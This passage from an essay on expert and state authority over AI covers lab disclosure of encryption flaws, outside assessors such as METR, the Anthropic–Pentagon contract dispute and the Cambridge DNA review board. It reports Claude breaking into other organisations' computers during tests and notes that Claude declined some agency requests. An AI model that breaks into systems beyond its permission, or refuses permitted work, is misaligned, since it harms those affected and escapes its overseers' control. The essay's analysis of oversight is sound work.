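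Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had reported these promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They did not name an algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They urged everyone to move to newer encryption, which relies on different mathematics, and said their own systems would switch by mid-2027.

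The claim is more credible than most of what laboratories say about unreleased models. Two competitors found weaknesses separately, and the government agency best able to check them warned the public. That agency breaks codes and usually gains by keeping weaknesses secret, so its warning would be surprising if these weren't real.

Withholding the methods is easy to defend, since they would help attackers more than anyone else. The case for withholding the algorithm's name is weaker, because people who run hospital or bank computers need it to decide what to replace first. But attackers who knew the name would know where to look, and a weakness is easier to find once they know it exists.

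*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how people guessed at the missing information. The head of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said it had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both of the main families of encryption on the web were affected. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred a likely target from the algorithms the NSA told people to remove in its guidance. Soghoian worries that a panicked upgrade will cost far more than a planned one and will take important systems offline.

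If Valsorda's inference is correct, a foreign intelligence service could have made it just as easily. The secrecy would then mostly keep the information from people who lack the time or skill to work it out, which is close to the opposite of its purpose.

The dates are the hardest omission to justify, because the public needs them to judge whether the companies and the government warned people soon enough. The laboratories could argue that a precise timeline would reveal which model made the discovery and how long it took, which might help someone repeat it. But VandeHei traces the private conversations back to the summer, and the people who decided to wait until December are also withholding the evidence about whether they should have waited.

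Secrecy about a danger is easiest to defend when it covers only the details an attacker would need and people at risk learn enough to protect themselves. It also needs to end at a point that doesn't depend on what suits the people keeping the secret. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Replacing the internet's encryption takes years, so 90 days would be too short, but the companies and the government could still commit to a disclosure date.

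Someone who has no use for the secret should also be able to examine it. The NSA had a use for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it reportedly exploited for spying for more than five years without telling Microsoft. It told the company only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited the flaw. The thieves published the tool in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it, disrupting hospitals across England.

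The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Soghoian adds that the agency has proposed getting a "first look" at findings. He would prefer that NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for the government, and he wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss what they learn. As he understands it, people who know the details now have to keep them secret and would lose access to further information if they spoke.

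People can sometimes prove a result while keeping their method secret. Someone who has broken a cipher, for example, can ask outsiders for an encrypted message and send back what it says. The laboratories may not be able to do this, because they had not broken encryption. Independent cryptographers could instead check the mathematics in private and publish their opinion of how serious it is.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

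Laboratories have begun to show outside assessors evidence that they won't show the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for every frontier company to give outside assessors continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement, with METR, in October 2026. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements vary a good deal.

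| Assessment | What the assessors could see | What the company could do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part (it did neither) |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other unpublished data | Redact unpublished information, though METR could say so |
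| Six METR staff inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| Four organisations inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

A veto matters even if the company never admits to using it. Suppose assessors write ten reviews, half of them critical, and the company blocks four of the critical ones. The public sees six reviews, five of them favourable, and all six may be honest. Anthropic let METR publish a critical review in October, so it evidently wasn't blocking every critical review. But readers couldn't have known about a blocked review unless someone told them.

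Redactions do less harm if assessors may say what effect they had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on what was missing. Readers then know how much they are taking on trust. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of danger from AI that automates research.

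Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

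METR's published verdicts are some evidence against the worry about friendship. Besides its criticisms in October and November, METR had found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. A captive assessor would be unlikely to write that. But METR may still be too gentle in ways that outsiders can't see, and Anthropic kept releasing models after February.

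The small number of assessors limits how much they can check themselves. When Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first automated pass flagged 9.2 million of them for a second pass. Six people can't read even a small fraction of that many transcripts, so they have to rely on AI tools, samples and what employees tell them.

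The same search shows that assessors can be useful before they have read anything. Anthropic had already looked through about 141,000 transcripts and reported three break-ins in July. While assembling material to share with METR, it found a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for an outside assessor made Anthropic look again, though it might eventually have found the fourth break-in anyway.

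Cotra thinks assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. They could also tell careful assessors from friendly ones, which would make it harder for a laboratory to get away with choosing a friendly one. She admits that METR falls short of this. In its report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not share its prompts.

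None of these assessors can order a laboratory to do anything, and on Estlund's argument their knowledge wouldn't entitle them to. Their weakness is that they need the laboratory's permission to learn anything. The law puts supervisors inside banks, and a bank can't remove them after a harsh report. Anthropic, however, could end METR's access at any time. Outsiders would probably find out and could give the company's next assurance less weight, but they would have lost their best means of checking it.

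## Companies and governments as claimants to authority

Anthropic could legally shut METR out, because nobody can make a company deal with an assessor it doesn't want. It used a similar freedom against a much more powerful body in February 2026, when it refused to supply Claude on the terms demanded by the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Each side accused the other of claiming a power it didn't have.

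### Two restrictions and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without human involvement. These restrictions caused no trouble for a long time. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon added an agreement worth up to $200 million, with both restrictions in force.

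That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses" on a new platform. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a term meant for suppliers who might sabotage what they sell, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

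Amodei refused in public on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it could choose another contractor, and he said Anthropic would help with the handover. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

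The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred anyone doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal notice reached the company on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, had emailed him a new draft of the contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

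Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions on regulation. The laws also differ in that the one before Lin covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before Katsas covers manipulation by "any person".

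The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. The full court had not decided by 20 November, which left Anthropic with a win in one court and a loss in the other. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026)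 expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What expertise adds to each refusal

Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly technical. He thinks they may one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models aren't reliable enough to run them. In a January email to the Pentagon, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. A manufacturer that warns of its product's limits deserves to be believed, at least until somebody tests the product.

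The Pentagon can test this itself, because it evaluates each new Claude model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. Officers also know things that Anthropic doesn't, such as how often an enemy jams the radio link to a drone and how often exhausted people pick the wrong target. Suppose, using invented figures, that Claude would pick the wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 strikes and human operators in 30. Claude would then seem safer. But an Anthropic engineer might point out that people mostly make such mistakes separately, while every copy of Claude has the same flaws, so one unexpected snowfall could fool hundreds of copies on the same day. Expertise in AI helps people spot that risk, but it can't determine how many wrong strikes a military advantage is worth, just as it couldn't set the two ministers' thresholds for a halt.

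The objection to mass domestic surveillance is mostly moral and legal. Amodei notes that the American government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI could automatically assemble those scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. He considers such surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and says that where it is legal, the law has not caught up with AI.

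Anthropic's expertise supports the claim about what AI could assemble, and also the company's narrower warning to the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But building the tool gives nobody special insight into how much privacy people should give up for security. Civil-liberties lawyers and people whom the police have watched probably know more about that than Anthropic's engineers.

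This doesn't mean Anthropic should have given way on surveillance. The company needed only a right to refuse, not a right to decide for the country, and people can have a right to refuse without knowing better than anyone else. A printer, for example, can turn down a pamphlet she finds hateful without being an expert in ethics, because she is deciding only what she will print.

The technical objection to autonomous weapons will also disappear if Claude becomes reliable enough, and Amodei offered to help with research to improve its reliability. But more capable models would only strengthen the objection to surveillance.

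### Whether Anthropic claimed a veto

Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He added that the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces. Amodei had already told CBS that no one elected him.

Anthropic's terms could stop the Pentagon only from using Claude for two purposes. They did not give Anthropic a veto over the purposes themselves, because the Pentagon could still pursue both with another company's model or without one. Hegseth had told Amodei three days earlier that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

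Michael had better evidence for the charge. He told the California court that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the restrictions themselves, and Michael describes an offer to relax them. Michael's worry is still reasonable, because offering exceptions brought Anthropic closer to giving orders than refusing outright did. A commander can plan around a fixed rule, but if an exception depends on a phone call, an executive in San Francisco decides during a battle whether a particular mission goes ahead.

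Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argued that even an innocuous term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires somebody to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that helps make those judgments therefore has a say in government policy.

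The podcast host Rob Wiblin replied to Luckey and other critics of Anthropic in a recording on 25 March. Wiblin (2026) accepts that Luckey's worry might be a good reason for the Pentagon to end the contract and buy from someone easier to work with. But he thinks Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean both that elected leaders should control the armed forces and that people should do whatever those leaders ask. Wiblin argues that a democracy has to leave people free to turn down work they oppose without facing crushing retaliation.

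Wiblin has the better argument in this exchange. The answer to Luckey's question is obviously "elected leaders", but a company can agree with that and still decline to sell them something. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a stronger case for the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Once soldiers rely on a tool, the supplier's conditions can hurt them in a way that a refusal at the start would not. But the Pentagon embedded Claude knowing about both conditions, which were in the terms from the beginning.

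Some of Wiblin's replies are weaker. He cites a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies restrict military use of their tools as said the military should use them however it wants. This weakens the claim of anyone who says they speak for the public against Anthropic, but public support doesn't give a company the authority of a public office. Wiblin also suggests that a far-sighted secretary might welcome contractual limits on a less scrupulous successor, but the successor could renegotiate the contract, so a law would bind them more reliably.

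### The argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, defended the government on different grounds. In Wiblin's account, Thompson starts from Amodei's own comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is right, a company that builds powerful AI is building power that could rival the American military's, and no government will tolerate that. Thompson thinks international law ultimately depends on who is strongest, and he applies the same reasoning to domestic politics, concluding that Anthropic could either accept a subservient position or expect the government to try to destroy it.

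Wiblin agrees that powerful governments may well behave this way, but replies that an act can be predictable and still be wrong. He also doubts that the government had Thompson's reasons. If officials had believed that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, they would presumably have proposed rules for the whole industry. Instead they punished one company, Anthropic, and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. In that contract they accepted termination conditions that they had called intolerable when they came from Anthropic.

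A right based on strength would also last only as long as the strength did. If a laboratory became able to disable the Pentagon's computers, it would have the right to do so under Thompson's argument. Anyone who thinks the laboratory would be wrong must believe that the state's claim is based on something besides power.

A more moderate version of Thompson's argument is that a state that lets a private group grow strong enough to ignore the law can no longer protect anyone else's rights, so it should regulate frontier laboratories before they reach that point. This is a good reason for a law that binds all of these laboratories. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, suggested that people who had wanted government control of AI were inconsistent to oppose the Pentagon. But Wiblin points out that someone can support letting a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when he demands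 bribes to let people through.

### When a refusal becomes control

The owner of a village's only well can run the village by deciding who may drink, without giving any orders. Whether refusing to supply people leaves them free depends on what else they can use and how long it takes them to switch.

Anthropic wasn't the only company that could supply the military with AI, but its position was stronger than Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests. It was the first frontier company on the government's classified networks, where the military used Claude to analyse intelligence and plan operations. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was close to finishing the switch, about seven months after the break. If Anthropic had threatened during those months to turn Claude off unless the Pentagon changed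 its policies, it would have been using the military's dependence on Claude to control the military.

Anthropic made no such threat, and Lin found that it couldn't have carried one out. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Amodei also offered to keep supplying Claude for as long as the changeover took. That offer matters a good deal in distinguishing refusal from control, because a supplier that leaves with enough notice gives up the power it had over people who depended on it.

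Several refusals can together have an effect that none would have alone. By 2016, more than 20 American and European drug companies had stopped American prisons from using their products in lethal injections. Pfizer then did the same, which closed the last open source of approved drugs for executions. The shortage delayed many executions but did not end them, because some states bought from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order and others turned to different methods. None of the companies claimed authority over criminal justice, but together they obstructed a lawful policy.

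If every frontier laboratory refused to let its models run autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would find it harder to get a substitute than the prisons did, because no small workshop can make a frontier model to order. Each company might be within its rights to refuse. But if the companies agreed to refuse together, they would in effect have made a law on weapons that nobody had voted for. The case for letting elected officials override them would then be much stronger than it was in February 2026, when only one supplier had refused and others were available.

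Katsas was concerned that buyers can read and reject a contract, but whatever values Anthropic trains into Claude come with the model and are harder to see. He noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from national-security work. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, who later dissented, said she saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

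Lin had looked closely at the refusal that the government's lawyers kept citing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests, and Anthropic helped fix the problem when it found out. The lawyers also conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. This helps Anthropic's case but is a problem for the Pentagon, because if officials can't tell what a supplier has trained into a model, they have to rely on the supplier's honesty whichever company they choose. A laboratory could gain a great deal of power over a government this way without anyone accepting that it had authority.

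### Authority that comes from office

Hegseth almost certainly knows less about how Claude fails than a junior engineer at Anthropic does, but American law lets whoever holds his office decide whether the Pentagon buys it. Neither court asked which side understood AI better. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Katsas held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility. Judge Lin ruled against the government but said that the Pentagon was free to choose its own suppliers.

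Trump mixed a claim based on office with one based on knowledge. He wrote that decisions about how to fight wars belong to the commander-in-chief, and that the people running Anthropic "have no idea what the real World is all about". The second claim adds nothing to his authority, because whether the decision is his depends on the law, not on whether he understands the world better than the company does. Treating superior knowledge as a source of authority is the expert/boss fallacy, whether a president or an engineer does it.

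A state can lack expertise and still have authority at home. Congress could order every American laboratory to stop training new models, and the laboratories would normally have a duty to obey even if most legislators couldn't explain how a model works. An agency couldn't create the same duty just by saying it had seen secret evidence. The officials who asked the laboratories to pause their work on encryption would have needed a law to turn that request into an order.

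Officials who go beyond the law lose this advantage. Lin found that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The law allowed the label only if no milder measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which milder measures officials had considered. If Lin is right, Hegseth reached his decision in the way that Brennan's competence principle condemns, and his order had no authority even though he held the proper office. But Katsas, who reviewed the exclusion under the other law, thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for it.

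Whichever judge is right, Anthropic could challenge the order in court, and Congress could change the law behind it. By the end of July, a defence bill included a clause that would forbid officials to label a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer ordered to halt by a rival laboratory would have no comparable way to contest the decision within that laboratory. This is the main reason the state's claim to authority is better, and the dispute shows how much that advantage depends on officials obeying the courts.

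### People who live elsewhere

Anthropic's restriction on surveillance protects only Americans. Amodei wrote that he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the restriction does not protect a shopkeeper in Karachi whose phone records interest an American agency. The Pentagon's standard of "any lawful use" gives her little protection either, because American law protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects Americans. The restriction on autonomous weapons may protect her, but only until the models improve. She cannot vote in American elections and is not a party to the contract.

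As with nuclear weapons, most of the potential victims are in the shopkeeper's position, since about 24 in every 25 people live outside the United States. Suppose Congress took the best advice, debated for a year and then allowed a company to build a system that might escape control. Its decision would settle what the company could do under American law, but it is hard to see why it would oblige the shopkeeper to bear the risk. Estlund's defence of democracy depends on a procedure that gives everyone under its authority an equal vote, and she has no vote in American elections. Superior knowledge wouldn't supply the missing authority, because people in different countries have no reason to obey the same expert.

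Governments regularly affect foreigners without asking them. When the American central bank raises interest rates, people in Brazil can lose their jobs. Some democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Applied strictly, that principle would give Brazilians a vote on American interest rates, which few people want, so being affected by a decision doesn't seem to be enough to entitle someone to a say in it.

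States have sometimes recognised that exposing people to a serious danger is different. Between the world wars, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal held in 1941 that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada's authority over the smelter didn't extend to the farmers downwind, and by the same reasoning, American permission to build a dangerous AI system wouldn't be enough for people elsewhere. But the tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The farmers could show their damaged fields, while people who fear an AI catastrophe can't produce such evidence until it is too late.

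A government that wanted to stop AI development abroad would have no authority there either. If the US government ordered developers in Shanghai to switch off their machines, its order would not give them a duty to obey. US elections and laws determine only who can act on behalf of Americans. The US government might be entitled to use force in self-defence, but only under the same conditions as a laboratory. The Chinese government could make the same case for destroying a data centre in Texas.

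## Ways to use expert knowledge without expert rule

A government can have authority over AI companies without understanding their models, but it will probably use that authority badly unless people who understand the models take part in its decisions. These experts can take part without ruling, as experts on medicines and aircraft safety already do.

### Experts in office

One way is to appoint experts to posts whose authority rests on something other than their expertise, such as an election or a law. People then have to obey an expert because she holds the post, and her expertise is only a reason to have given it to her. Viehoff calls the view that experts should fill such posts the expertise-office claim, and distinguishes it from the epistocratic claim that people have to obey someone because she is an expert.

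Suppose a law lets an AI safety commissioner suspend a laboratory's training runs, and a minister appoints a mediocre engineer over a brilliant applicant. The applicant can complain about the appointment, but the laboratories still have to obey the commissioner.

Viehoff considers three versions of the claim that experts should be appointed to official posts. He accepts only the weakest, that there is *some* reason to prefer the more reliable candidate, which other considerations can outweigh. An important one is the value of making decisions as equals, which may be what gives the post its authority. He sees no basis for saying that experts have a right to these posts, since a country could honour their knowledge with money or a framed note of congratulations. He also doesn't think there is normally a conclusive reason to appoint them. There might be one if experts already had authority of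 their own, because people could then get conflicting orders from the expert and the official. But if experts seldom have political authority, such conflicts seldom arise.

Even this weak version avoids the difficulty that defeated the epistocratic claim, because people who already accept a post's authority benefit from having a better judge in it, whether or not they can tell that she is better. Only the people who choose her need to be able to tell, so a minister who takes good advice could find a commissioner whom the public would never have picked. Viehoff adds that people who write the rules for filling a post should allow for their own mistakes, particularly if the rules will last for decades. For example, a law that reserved the commissioner's job for people who had trained large models would require the wrong expertise if the main danger turned out to be how armies used those models.

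The chief scientist in Viehoff's epidemic example is a different case. People obey her for her expertise, but only to carry out a duty they have already imposed on themselves democratically. Viehoff doesn't count this as a core case of political authority, because she doesn't have the final say on what people should do, all things considered. That limit is an advantage for AI. A chief AI scientist could tell companies how to test their models, but her instructions would no longer bind anyone if the legislature repealed the law requiring the tests.

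### Dividing the work

Deciding how much to leave to the chief scientist is harder. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose a society's aims and that politicians, officials and experts work out the means. On Plato's ship, the passengers would choose the port and the navigator would steer. Christiano later added that policymakers should rely only on theories that a fair number of experts take seriously.

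This division suits some decisions about AI well. If people want encryption that will withstand future computers, they can leave the mathematics to cryptographers. It suits a halt to AI development less well, because most people want both to avoid a catastrophe and to cure diseases soon, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. An expert who chose the means would also be making that trade-off for them. The two ministers with thresholds of 10 and 2 per cent could agree on every aim and still vote differently. The filter wouldn't help them much either, since qualified experts put the danger anywhere from almost zero to 99 per cent.

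A legislature can take back part of the decision from experts by writing the trade-off into the law. For example, it could require tests with at most a 5 per cent chance of missing a model that sabotages one task in 1,000. Engineers can work out that this takes about 3,000 test tasks, and legislators who know nothing about AI can debate whether 5 per cent is low enough. Someone would still need to monitor the value judgments that scientists make when they classify unclear results.

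In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick doubt that elected officials simply pursue the ends citizens choose. They think officials rule, and that a well-designed representative democracy is a kind of epistocracy that escapes Estlund's objections. They describe two ways elections can produce competent rulers. The first, which they call treatment, gives whoever holds office reasons to decide well. A member of the House of Representatives casts one of 435 votes, while a voter in a national election casts one of perhaps 150 million, so the member has much more reason to study a bill. She also wants to keep her job. The second is selection, in which repeated elections keep officials who do well and remove those who don't.

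This doesn't require anyone to accept a ranking of citizens by wisdom, because everyone has an equal vote in choosing the officials. Landa and Pevnick point out that rotating the rulers would not be enough. If a country gave everyone an IQ test every four years and let only the top tenth vote, power would change hands regularly, but people could still reasonably object to the test. They also say their account describes what good institutions could achieve, and that many existing democracies fall well short.

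Treatment, in which holding office builds expertise, probably works for AI, since legislators who have to vote on an AI bill can hold hearings and hire staff. Selection, in which voters choose capable officials, works badly. Voters can reward a mayor who handles floods well because floods recur, but nobody would be left to vote out a government that allowed human extinction. If a government prevented it, voters would see only the burdens of prevention. Elections also reward general skills, such as making deals across many subjects, so they are more likely to produce officials who can choose and question experts than officials who understand AI. However, the expertise-office claim mostly requires officials to choose experts well.

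The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different objection to these arrangements. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that people who must blindly defer to others are no longer governing themselves, even if the others make better decisions. She accepts delegating work to people whom citizens can supervise, but objects when citizens cannot examine the reasons for a decision and contest it. She applies this objection to panels of randomly chosen citizens as well as to experts.

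Taken strictly, her objection would rule out most technical regulation, because hardly anyone can check the wiring of an aircraft. But deference isn't blind if someone with different interests can check the work and report a mistake. Published mathematics easily meets that condition, while an assessor's review of a laboratory's secret evidence meets it only in part. Her objection is strongest against leaving experts to decide whether AI development should continue, because many of the reasons for and against a halt are about what people value, and citizens can judge those as well as anyone.

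### Asilomar and the Cambridge board

In the 1970s, a dispute over recombinant DNA tested whether laypeople can examine experts' reasons on a dangerous technology. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, and in 1974 some of them called for a pause in certain experiments because they feared creating new diseases. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and after four days agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with stricter containment at each higher level, and put off the riskiest ones, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

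Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) describes how relieved the scientists were to think they had escaped federal legislation, or "cops in the lab". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, adopted their approach in guidelines it released in June 1976.

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a new laboratory at the second-highest level of containment. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the people who wrote the guidelines were the ones doing the experiments, and compared this to the tobacco industry writing guidelines for tobacco safety. He also divided the question much as Christiano would, saying that the choice of pipette was a scientific issue but whether to go ahead with the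 research was a matter of social policy.

One councillor, David Clem, decided he couldn't evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how the scientists had drawn up their rules. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, reasoned that a layman had to decide when Nobel prizewinners disagreed, and he decided to side with the objectors. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted five to four on 7 July for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council also asked for a board to review them.

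The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter to the council, kept among the papers of the City of Cambridge (1976), why he had rejected two obvious ways of forming the board. If he mixed supporters and opponents with neutral citizens, each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. If he appointed biologists, he would struggle to find any who hadn't already made up their minds, since the dispute had begun among scientists. He therefore chose residents from different walks of life, including a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer and a former mayor. One member was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, but none had done research in biology, according to Cambridge Day. (Accounts put the number of members at seven, eight or nine.)

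The board could question the universities' own safety committees and, with Sullivan's approval, hire scientific consultants. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. According to the 1977 newspaper report *One city's concern*, the board concluded that neither the risks nor the advantages of the experiments were properly known. In January 1977, it still recommended unanimously that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. Probably the most important was that experiments at Harvard's planned level of containment use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The board also wanted laboratories to monitor their workers' health.

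The following month the council unanimously passed almost all of this into law. The law also covered privately funded laboratories, which the NIH guidelines did not.

The research turned out to be safe, but that is weak evidence of the board's competence, because a board that simply copied the NIH would also have been right. The reactions of scientists on both sides are better evidence. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald, a Nobel prizewinner who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the rule on weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary. The board had found that rule in a University of Michigan study. Its members compared experts' proposals and chose among them.

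This is good evidence that a few laypeople with five months and the right to ask questions can judge a technical dispute. It is much weaker evidence that the public can, since most people heard none of the 75 hours and had to trust those who did. Lafont's objection would apply if the board had made the final decision, but the elected council made it.

The board also had an easier task than a similar board on AI would have, because its witnesses could describe the experiments openly, whereas an AI board would need to see evidence about unreleased models. The board mostly considered the danger its witnesses were arguing about. George Church, a geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks the debate was almost entirely about accidents and completely ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. Those choosing witnesses for an AI board would need to ensure that someone raised the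 dangers neither side was discussing.

Regulation did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. King thinks companies came partly because they knew what the rules were. Lipson (2023), in *Local Public Health and Biosafety in the Life Sciences sector*, describes the committees that now oversee such laboratories as a compromise between letting researchers govern themselves and making them answer to the public.

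### Who chooses the experts on AI

Several bodies now offer governments or the public independent advice on AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and has about 100 contributing experts. The United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel in August 2025. In November 2026, a group of cryptographers assessed findings from Anthropic's model about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind much of the newer encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

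The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, also gives scientists a role. Its signatories, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

| Arrangement | Who chooses the experts | What the experts may decide | Who can overrule them |
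|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge review board, 1976 | The city manager | What to recommend about the research | The elected council |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain appointed the chair; about 30 countries and several international bodies nominate advisers | What the evidence shows, without recommending policies | Each government, by reaching its own view |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them | What the evidence shows | Each government, by reaching its own view |
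| Cryptographers' panel | The cryptographers who formed it | What to conclude and recommend | Standards agencies and companies, by ignoring its advice |
| Superintelligence statement | It does not specify | Whether development would be safe | The public, by refusing its support; nobody, if scientists don't agree |

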